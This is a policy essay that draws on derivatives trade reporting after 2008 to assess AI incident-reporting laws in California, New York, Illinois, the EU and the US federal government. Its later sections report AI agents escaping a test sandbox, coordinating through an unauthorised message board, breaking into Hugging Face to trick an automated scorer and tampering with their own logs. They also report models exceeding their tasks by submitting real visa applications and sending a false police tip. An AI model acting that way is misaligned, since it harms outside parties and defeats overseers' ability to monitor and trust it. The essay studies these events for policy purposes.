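# How to design AI incident and capability reporting without silent gaps, using the record of derivatives reporting

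## Derivatives reporting after 2008 and what a silent gap is

Derivatives reporting is the legal duty to send the details of privately traded financial contracts to a central database that regulators can consult. Most large economies adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when officials found that they could not tell which firms owed what to whom. Even with this duty in place, regulators have failed to see some large positions. This history is useful to anyone who drafts or judges an AI reporting law. California, New York and the European Union have begun to ask AI developers for reports, but they have much less experience of how such reports go missing.

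### What regulators could not see in 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a share. In a swap, the kind that matters most here, two parties exchange payments that depend on a price, a rate or a credit event. Suppose a manufacturer has borrowed $100 million at a rate that moves with the market and wants a fixed cost instead. It agrees to pay a bank 4% a year on $100 million and to receive the market rate in return. If the market rate is 5%, the bank owes the manufacturer a net $1 million that year; if it is 3%, the manufacturer owes the bank $1 million. The $100 million, which traders call the notional amount, never changes hands. Notional totals run to trillions of dollars, but they are a poor guide to how much anyone could lose.

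A credit default swap works more like insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named borrower or security defaults. The seller earns a steady income but may suddenly owe a great deal. American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, sold this protection through an affiliate that traded out of London under managers in Connecticut. Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, put the affiliate's credit book at a peak notional amount of $527 billion in 2007. When rating agencies downgraded AIG in mid-September 2008, it could no longer raise the tens of billions of dollars in collateral that its trading partners were demanding. US taxpayers put in $180 billion. Of the first $90 billion, $60 billion passed through AIG to other financial firms.

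No public authority had the job of watching these contracts. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from overseeing AIG's credit default swaps, even though the swaps resembled insurance. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel Congress set up to explain the crisis, traced much of the problem to a 2000 law that banned federal and state regulation of privately traded derivatives. Federal Reserve officials told GAO, Congress's audit office, that they became acutely aware of AIG's condition only in September 2008, about a year after the first warning signs. They knew little more about Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed that month. Four weeks before the failure, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created. The commission called the contracts between large institutions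 "unseen and unknown" and concluded that they had added to the panic.

Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the commission, argued that the inquiry had never found evidence that credit default swaps spread the crisis from firm to firm, and that AIG looked like an outlier (ThinkAdvisor, 2011). He may be right about causes, but the case for reporting depends only on the fact that officials had to choose which firms to rescue without knowing which others would fail.

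The commission also found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of their mortgage derivatives, and that regulators elsewhere had ample powers they chose not to use. These findings are awkward for supporters of reporting, because a firm cannot report risks it does not understand, and regulators may not act on the data they receive. But a database of contract terms would at least have let an outsider add up AIG's positions, whether or not AIG's executives had done so.

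### What governments built

In September 2009 the leaders of the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of large economies, met in Pittsburgh and agreed to reform the derivatives market. O'Malia (2013), in *Speech by Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia*, listed four principles. Most privately traded derivatives should move to central trading platforms. They should pass through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and absorb the loss if one defaults. Firms should report them to a central database. Derivatives that do not pass through a clearing house should carry higher capital requirements. Reporting was meant to let regulators spot concentrations of risk. The leaders also committed to consistent standards across countries.

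The United States carried out the promise through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act created a new kind of institution, the swap data repository (usually called a trade repository outside the US), which collects and keeps records of other people's swaps. Every swap must be reported to one, whether or not it passes through a clearing house. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which already oversaw futures exchanges, restated this requirement when it rewrote its rules (CFTC 2020). Its *Swap Data Repositories* (2011) set out a repository's duties, which include accepting the data, confirming its accuracy with both parties to the trade and giving the CFTC direct electronic access.

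Congress divided the swaps market between the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The CFTC oversees most swaps, including those on interest rates, currencies, commodities and broad indices. The SEC oversees swaps on single securities and narrow groups of them. For example, a credit default swap on one company's bonds falls under the SEC, while one on a broad index of companies falls under the CFTC. The two agencies wrote separate rules, with different data fields and start dates. A swap that falls under both agencies must be reported to a repository for each agency, under the same identifying code.

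Tara Kruse of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, an industry body, criticised this arrangement at the House Committee on Agriculture's *Hearing to Review the G20 Swap Data Reporting Goals* (2016). She said that both agencies were carrying out the same statute, and that the split undermined their ability to combine their data and show Congress the whole of the risk. Her members pay for the duplication, so they have an interest in ending it, but combining the data is a real problem, because a fund that holds both kinds of swap appears in two sets of records, neither of which contains its total.

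The European Union's 2012 regulation, known as EMIR, covers all classes of derivatives without drawing such a line. The consolidated text from the European Union (2025) defines a trade repository in terms close to the American ones. Under *Article 9 Reporting obligation*, published online by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, firms must report each contract they enter into, and each later change or termination, by the end of the next working day. The EU generally requires both parties to report a trade, while the US requires only one to do so.

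### One trade, from signature to screen

Suppose the bank in the earlier example is a registered swap dealer, and it and the manufacturer agree their swap by telephone on a Monday. The US rule, published in the eCFR as *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2012), treats the swap as executed at the moment the agreement legally binds them, however they reached it.

The bank is the reporting party, so it chooses the repository. It gives the swap a unique code of up to 52 characters, which the trade keeps until it ends, and identifies itself and the manufacturer by their registered codes. It must send the repository the swap's terms, which are the parties, product, amount and end date, by the end of Tuesday. If neither party were a dealer or other large registered participant, the deadline would be Wednesday. If the parties had traded on a regulated platform, the platform would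 have sent this first report.

The repository checks the message against its validation rules and stores it. The bank must then report every event that changes its original report. If the two sides cancel half the swap in its third year, the bank must send a new message by the end of the next business day. If the manufacturer merges with a rival, the bank has until the end of the second business day, because the rule allows extra time for corporate events at the other party. The bank also sends an updated valuation and the collateral position every business day. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Open swaps reports provided to the Commission* requires the repository to send the CFTC a report on every open swap, sorted by unique code and covering every required field. A CFTC analyst can then combine the manufacturer's swap with the bank's thousands of others to see the bank's overall position.

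Both the bank and the manufacturer must also keep full records of the swap until it ends and for at least five years afterwards, and officials may inspect them on request. If the bank never reports the trade, the manufacturer's files still contain evidence of it, but someone has to think to look there to find it.

### Six ways to leave no trace

A silent coverage gap is activity that a reporting regime was meant to reveal but that produces no signal the regulator can see and use. Officials can notice a late report and follow it up, but in a silent gap they see just what they would if the activity had never taken place. This can happen in six ways.

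1. The activity is outside the definition. The US reporting rule names foreign exchange forwards and foreign exchange swaps in addition to everything that meets the general definition of a swap. Without those extra words, a bank could fairly conclude that it had nothing to report.
2. The activity is exempt, or below a threshold. EMIR spares certain foreign central banks from reporting. It also excuses non-financial companies from reporting valuations and collateral unless their derivatives activity passes a set level, as the CFTC noted when comparing regimes. Lawmakers chose these gaps deliberately, but the activity is no easier to see for that.
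3. The rule is not yet in force. Congress passed Dodd-Frank in July 2010, and the first dealers began to report on 31 December 2012. The SEC's half of the system came so much later that the investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021 before anyone had to report the swaps that sank it.
4. The activity sits outside the territory. US swap rules reach foreign activity only if it has a "direct and significant" connection with activity in the United States. O’Malia warned in 2013 that, without guidance from the CFTC, firms would have to decide for themselves which of their trades met that test.
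5. The activity is in scope, and no report is sent. John Rogers, the CFTC's chief information officer, told the House Committee on Agriculture of a $2.5 million fine on a major global bank for repeated failures, some of which were swaps it had not reported at all.
6. The report is sent, but nobody can use it or nobody reads it. Rogers also said that firms were recording one simple currency benchmark in seven or eight different ways, and this was three years after the CFTC had found its earliest swap data close to unusable.

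A firm has clearly broken a rule only if it withholds or garbles a required report. When a definition, an exemption, a start date or a border keeps activity out of the reports, everyone involved may be complying in full, and stricter enforcement would reveal nothing more. A gap can also have several causes at once. A statute kept AIG's swaps outside American regulation, and the affiliate that sold them traded in another country. The affiliate also belonged to a group that many people assumed was already regulated because the group was an insurer. Gensler listed that assumption among the standard arguments for leaving derivatives unregulated, and called it faulty.

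### Why zero is ambiguous

If a repository receives nothing from a firm for a week, the firm may be complying with EMIR. Under the official guidance reproduced in Better Regulation's *TR Question 11* (2020), firms need not send reports when they have not concluded, changed or ended a contract. But the repository would also receive nothing if the firm's software had failed, or if its lawyers had decided that its trades were out of scope.

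The problem arises with event reports, which a firm sends only when something happens. A state report is due at fixed intervals and describes how things stand, for example by listing every open trade. If a state report fails to arrive, the regulator can tell that it is missing because it knew the report was due. A nil return, a required statement that there was nothing to report in a period, gives an event-based system some of the same protection with little extra work.

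US swap reporting rules once let firms either report changes as they occurred or resend the full terms of every open swap each day. The CFTC ended the daily option in its 2020 rule because the repeated messages were swamping the databases. Repositories received about 30 million of them in January 2018 alone and, by the agency's estimate, over a billion in all. The exchange group CME, which also ran a repository, objected and proposed limiting updates to the final state of each changed swap at the end of the day. The CFTC accepted that limit but still dropped the daily option.

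The change seems right for swaps already in the database, since a message that repeats yesterday's terms adds nothing. It did make missing reports harder to notice, though not by much for dealers, because they still send valuations every business day and a failed feed soon becomes obvious. Smaller parties send no regular valuations, because the same 2020 rule released them from the quarterly ones they had owed before. A ten-year swap between two such firms can therefore lawfully produce one message at the start and nothing more until its terms change.

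The repository's own report on open swaps does not reveal the missing trade either, because it draws only on the reports the repository has received. It omits Monday's trade if the bank never reported it, and it still includes a terminated swap if nobody reported the termination. To find the missing trade, a regulator needs a list compiled from another source, such as the bank's own ledger or the other party's records.

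How much a regulator can learn from silence depends on how often there is something to report. Let *p* be the chance that a firm has a reportable event in a given period, and *r* the chance that it reports the event when it has one. The chance of an empty period is then 1 − *pr*. Take a busy dealer that trades on 99 days out of 100. If it files reliably, with *r* at 0.95, about 6% of its days will be empty. If it files half the time, about half will be. The regulator can tell these two dealers apart within a few weeks without opening a single report. (The figures are invented, and they treat a day's trades as reported all together or not at all.)

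### How far the comparison with AI holds

The six ways a silent gap can arise apply to AI reporting almost unchanged, because they follow from the parts that any reporting duty must have: a definition, exemptions, a start date, a territory, a sender and a reader. The methods for noticing a missing report carry over to AI much less well.

If AI incidents are rare, a regulator can't judge compliance by counting reports. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of a reportable incident in any month. Over ten years, it would file about six reports if it reported 95% of its incidents, and about three if it reported half. That difference is too small to distinguish good compliance from bad, and the technology would have changed greatly by then. The true rate may be higher than 5% and will differ between companies, but nobody knows what it is. Regulators therefore lack the baseline they have for a large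 derivatives dealer, which is known to trade every day.

Swaps are also easy to count. Each begins at a legally defined moment, when the parties become bound, and has written terms. AI incidents are harder to count because somebody must notice that a model did something odd, work out that the model was the cause, and judge the result serious enough to report. Each step can take weeks, and two careful engineers may disagree. *Bubble, Bubble, AI’s Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) gives the example of 5 August 2024, when Japanese and US share prices plunged. The International Monetary Fund linked the fall to algorithmic trading, yet the event does not appear in the existing database of AI incidents, which depends on volunteers and news reports. It is unclear what an entry would have contained, since many firms' programs were trading that day and no single firm could say that the incident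 was its own.

A swap also leaves two sets of records, because each party must keep its own file, and the parties have opposite interests in the contract. When an AI developer uses a model internally, often before release, the company may hold the only logs. If the model harms someone outside the company, the victim is a kind of counterparty, but may not know that an AI system was involved and has no duty to keep records. Pairing, in which a regulator matches two reports of the same trade to find reports that lack a partner, therefore has no ready equivalent for much of what AI developers do.

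Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok nevertheless think post-trade reporting is worth borrowing, at least for AI in capital markets. They propose a global database, run to regulatory standards, that combines post-trade reporting with the incident records kept in healthcare and aviation. To protect confidential business information, the database would hide the time of each incident and keep measures expressed as percentages. They tried the design on 2,999 synthetic incidents modelled on published ones, and found that the type of AI system had far more influence on trading behaviour than its location did. Finance is the favourable case for this design because other parties already hold records of the trades around an incident. But synthetic incidents can test only how well the database sorts the reports it holds, not whether firms would send any. Hiding the times would also make reports harder to check,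 because the time of an event is one of the first things an investigator would use to match a report against somebody else's records.

Capabilities fit the pattern of trade reporting worst of all. A model's ability to find security flaws, for example, involves no other party and often has no clear starting date, and its measured level can depend on how hard the testers tried. The closest thing in swap reporting is probably the daily valuation, in which a dealer estimates the current value of a contract it already holds. That is a state report, and a regulator who wants to know what models can do will likely need state reports too, because there may be no definite event to prompt a developer to report.

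AI regulators have an easier task in one respect, because only a small number of companies train the most capable AI models. An official who hears nothing from one of them for a month can call and ask. Swap reports come from thousands of firms, and Rogers told Congress that futures reporting was much simpler partly because relatively few firms take part in it.

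## What AI developers must report now

Three US states have passed laws that require the developers of frontier models to report incidents, but only California's is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act places one reporting duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and another on providers of high-risk AI systems. The US federal government has been demanding reports since October 2026, but the demand is not based on a statute.

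Nearly all of these rules call for event reports. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and these summaries are the nearest equivalent to a swap dealer's daily valuations.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour warning, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised, aggregated annual report from 1 January 2027 |
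| California SB 53, internal use | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Annual report from the department's AI office |
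| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is a potentially imminent risk of death or serious physical harm | The state | Developers' safety plans and reports on new models |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | No publication duty |
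| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days at most, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | No publication duty |
| US federal demand and guidance, no statute | AI developers | Incidents involving their models; the guidance adds near misses | Immediately | Federal officials | The guidance encourages public sharing |

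### California's definition of an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones must send risk summaries.

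The event that a developer must report is a critical safety incident. The term covers four situations:

1. Someone gains "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or bodily injury results.
2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
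4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", and does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

Catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person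 did it.

Only the deception clause can apply before harm occurs. This is partly because late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, as the committee recorded. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

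### When California's clock starts

The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must warn an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident" within 24 hours. The warning could go to a police force or a public safety agency, and need not go to the Office of Emergency Services.

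SB 53's reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, whereas the deadline for reporting a swap starts at the swap itself. SB 53's deadline therefore gives developers no reason to look harder for incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, its deadline could have shortened only the delay after Anthropic detected it, and most of the delay came before that.

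The report can be brief. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The office may ask for more, but the statute doesn't require it to ask for the model's name or version, the people affected, or a reference number that another regulator could use. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas a bank must report each change to a swap.

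Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

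The public will see much less. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents it has reviewed. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to remove a lot of detail to stop readers identifying the companies involved.

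### Regular summaries and reports on new models

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from ...". The duty applies even when nothing has gone wrong. It also covers unreleased models, which outsiders have few other ways to learn about. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but the enacted law keeps the summaries confidential.

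A developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" for these summaries by telling the office in writing. The statute requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that carried out none in a quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise, and the statute does not require it to file a nil return. But the office knows the agreed schedule, so it can notice a missed date and ask why. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage risk from internal use. A company that never assessed that risk would have trouble showing that it had followed its own framework.

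The law's version of a capability report is the transparency report. Every frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures, so two companies can measure the same ability in different ways and both comply. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets or security if they keep the full text for five years.

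Deployment means making a model available to a third party. A company therefore need not publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is, and the state must rely on the confidential summaries to learn of it.

A developer may eventually be able to comply with California's incident-reporting rules without reporting to California. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow that document counts as complying with this part of state law as long as it meets the federal standard, and violates state law if it doesn't. But the federal document need not require reports to California, so the office could stop learning of incidents unless federal officials passed them on.

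### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, but objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules.

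New York and Illinois define an incident essentially as California does, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), which adds that no known escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists the same four items for a New York report that California requires. The large difference is New York's 72-hour deadline, which the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's 15 days.

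How much sooner New York will receive reports depends on when the 72 hours begin. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written about the act before the March amendments, gives the starting point as "determining that an incident occurred". An engineer may notice strange behaviour, but the company may not determine what it was until a month later. OpenAI followed roughly this course after one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish. California's wording leaves the same problem, since a developer could argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until it knows that the event qualifies as one.

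Fisher Phillips also reported that covered developers would have to register with a new AI office in the department and pay fees to fund it. The amended text from the New York State Senate has a separate section on disclosure by large frontier developers. Registration could be as useful as the shorter deadline, because an office with a list of developers can at least tell which ones have never sent a report. Without a list, the office would have to work out which companies had passed the computing threshold.

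Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that most of its obligations fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* reports that the bill legislators passed gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is a potentially imminent risk of death or serious physical harm.

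Illinois goes significantly further than the other two states, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), because it requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance. An auditor with access to a company's logs might find an incident that the company never reported. But the requirements for audits and safety frameworks don't take effect until 1 January 2028, a year after the state disclosure requirement and whistleblower obligations begin on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

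The three laws resemble one another for political reasons. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed to gain support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

Suppose a developer discovers an incident at noon on Monday 4 January 2027 and knows at once that it meets the shared definition. The developer must tell New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday, and California by 19 January. If lives are at imminent risk, it must tell Illinois and, under California's law, a suitable authority by noon on Tuesday. The four items that California and New York require don't include a shared identifying code like the one used for a swap, so officials who wanted to combine their records would have to match incidents by date and description.

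### The European Union's two duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most powerful models. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission. A fixed deadline would make lateness easier to prove. The current wording can require a faster report when the danger is obvious, but developers and the AI Office may disagree about whether a delay was justified.

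Under the act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is wider than California's in most respects, since a single death or a rights violation that injures nobody can qualify, but it still requires that harm has occurred. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding. They think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

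Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run critical infrastructure. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if critical infrastructure has suffered serious disruption. If a recruitment company builds a screening tool on another firm's general-purpose model, the recruitment company must file the Article 73 report, while the model's developer reports to the AI Office under Article 55.

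The two duties also start on different dates. The obligations on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the rules on high-risk systems, but the EU has since amended that timetable. A provider must therefore check which date now applies to its type of system before relying on Article 73.

### Federal demands without a federal law

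Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Other laws cover some incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors. This rule may soon apply to Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. All 50 states require companies to tell people when certain kinds of personal data have leaked. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in its own tests may still not have to report it to anyone if no data leaked and neither investors nor consumers were hurt.

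The White House began to address this in the autumn, mostly through informal agreements. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration's new AI framework contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models caused before release. Later that month, leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a nonbinding pledge on controls and audits. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred term for AI.)

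The demand for incident reports followed an incident at Anthropic. According to Hoefer, a model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, but the department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had just created, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm.

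The task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The demand probably has some force, since these companies want the government's goodwill and contracts. But a regulator could not point to any legal provision that a company had broken by failing to report.

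At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. The process is meant to warn officials early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and that it started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

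The next day, the federal government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published a more precise text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines an SI control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The definition doesn't require injury or a victim outside the company, and it covers development and testing as well as use. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like such an incident.

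The word "uninstructed" excludes some events that might look the same as control incidents from outside. If an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, and the attack is not primarily a control incident. It may still be a cybersecurity incident, which the government defines separately. A developer would need to find the cause to know which label applied. The meaning of "significant" is also open to argument, and the agencies have left severity scores for future work.

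The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". California's definition has no general category for near misses. The agencies ask developers to follow ten voluntary practices, which include keeping evidence, opening a channel for outsiders to report problems, notifying the government and affected parties, and sharing information publicly. The widest definition of an AI incident in American policy therefore carries no duty to report, and the state laws that require reporting use a much narrower one.

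On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's plans include updating its incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

Companies also have a reason to withhold information, because a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what they knew and when. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force advised federal agencies in mid-November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage companies to report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor and a weak source for a policy change. If its account is right, within five weeks the administration went from calling disclosure an obligation to offering incentives for it.

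In the latest step, the task force's leaders and AI executives agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four central goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which cites the news site Semafor. Companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, a year before Illinois law begins to require audits, but the accord is still nonbinding.

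## Choosing which events and capabilities must be reported

A swap must be reported once it binds the two parties, whether or not anyone has lost money on it. If the law had required AIG to report only swaps that had already caused a serious loss, officials would still not have learned of its position until September 2008. Most AI incident rules require a report only after harm has occurred. A breach in July 2026 showed how much can go unreported under such rules.

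### The breach of Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well several of its unreleased and recent models could hack, with many of its usual safeguards switched off. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

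| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared file system, which becomes an unauthorised message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; the leaders in charge do not know what the message board means |
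| 8 July | With tests running again, agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
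| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

Hugging Face noticed the activity first. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct what had happened when OpenAI's staff got in touch. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives Hugging Face's early count of more than 17,000 automated actions. The number of agents emerged only in late August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days.

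Those figures come from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI invited to study the agents' behaviour. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the opening of their report, describes the terms. Three researchers worked unpaid at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives a longer period of 26 June to 13 July and adds that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. On either account, they did not investigate the late-May warning, which matters most for deciding when a report should be due.

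### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three categories of incident that require actual harm are easy to rule out.

The category for loss of control does not apply because nobody died or suffered bodily injury, although most people would call what happened in July a loss of control. The category for catastrophic harm is a little closer to applying because it can cover cyberattacks. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also treats intangible property as property, so the damage could arguably include stolen data. But the damage threshold is $1 billion, and the monetary harm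 to Hugging Face was limited.

That leaves the deception clause, which excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" and requires "materially increased catastrophic risk".

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena doubt this, and they seem to be right. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, but the behaviour in question is deception of the developer, and a test of one thing can still produce reportable conduct of another kind.

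When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The evidence that they did is now stronger. OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already knew how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents also made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A company could still argue that a test's scorer is not part of its "controls or monitoring", but that would be harder to argue about the logs. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before these findings came out.

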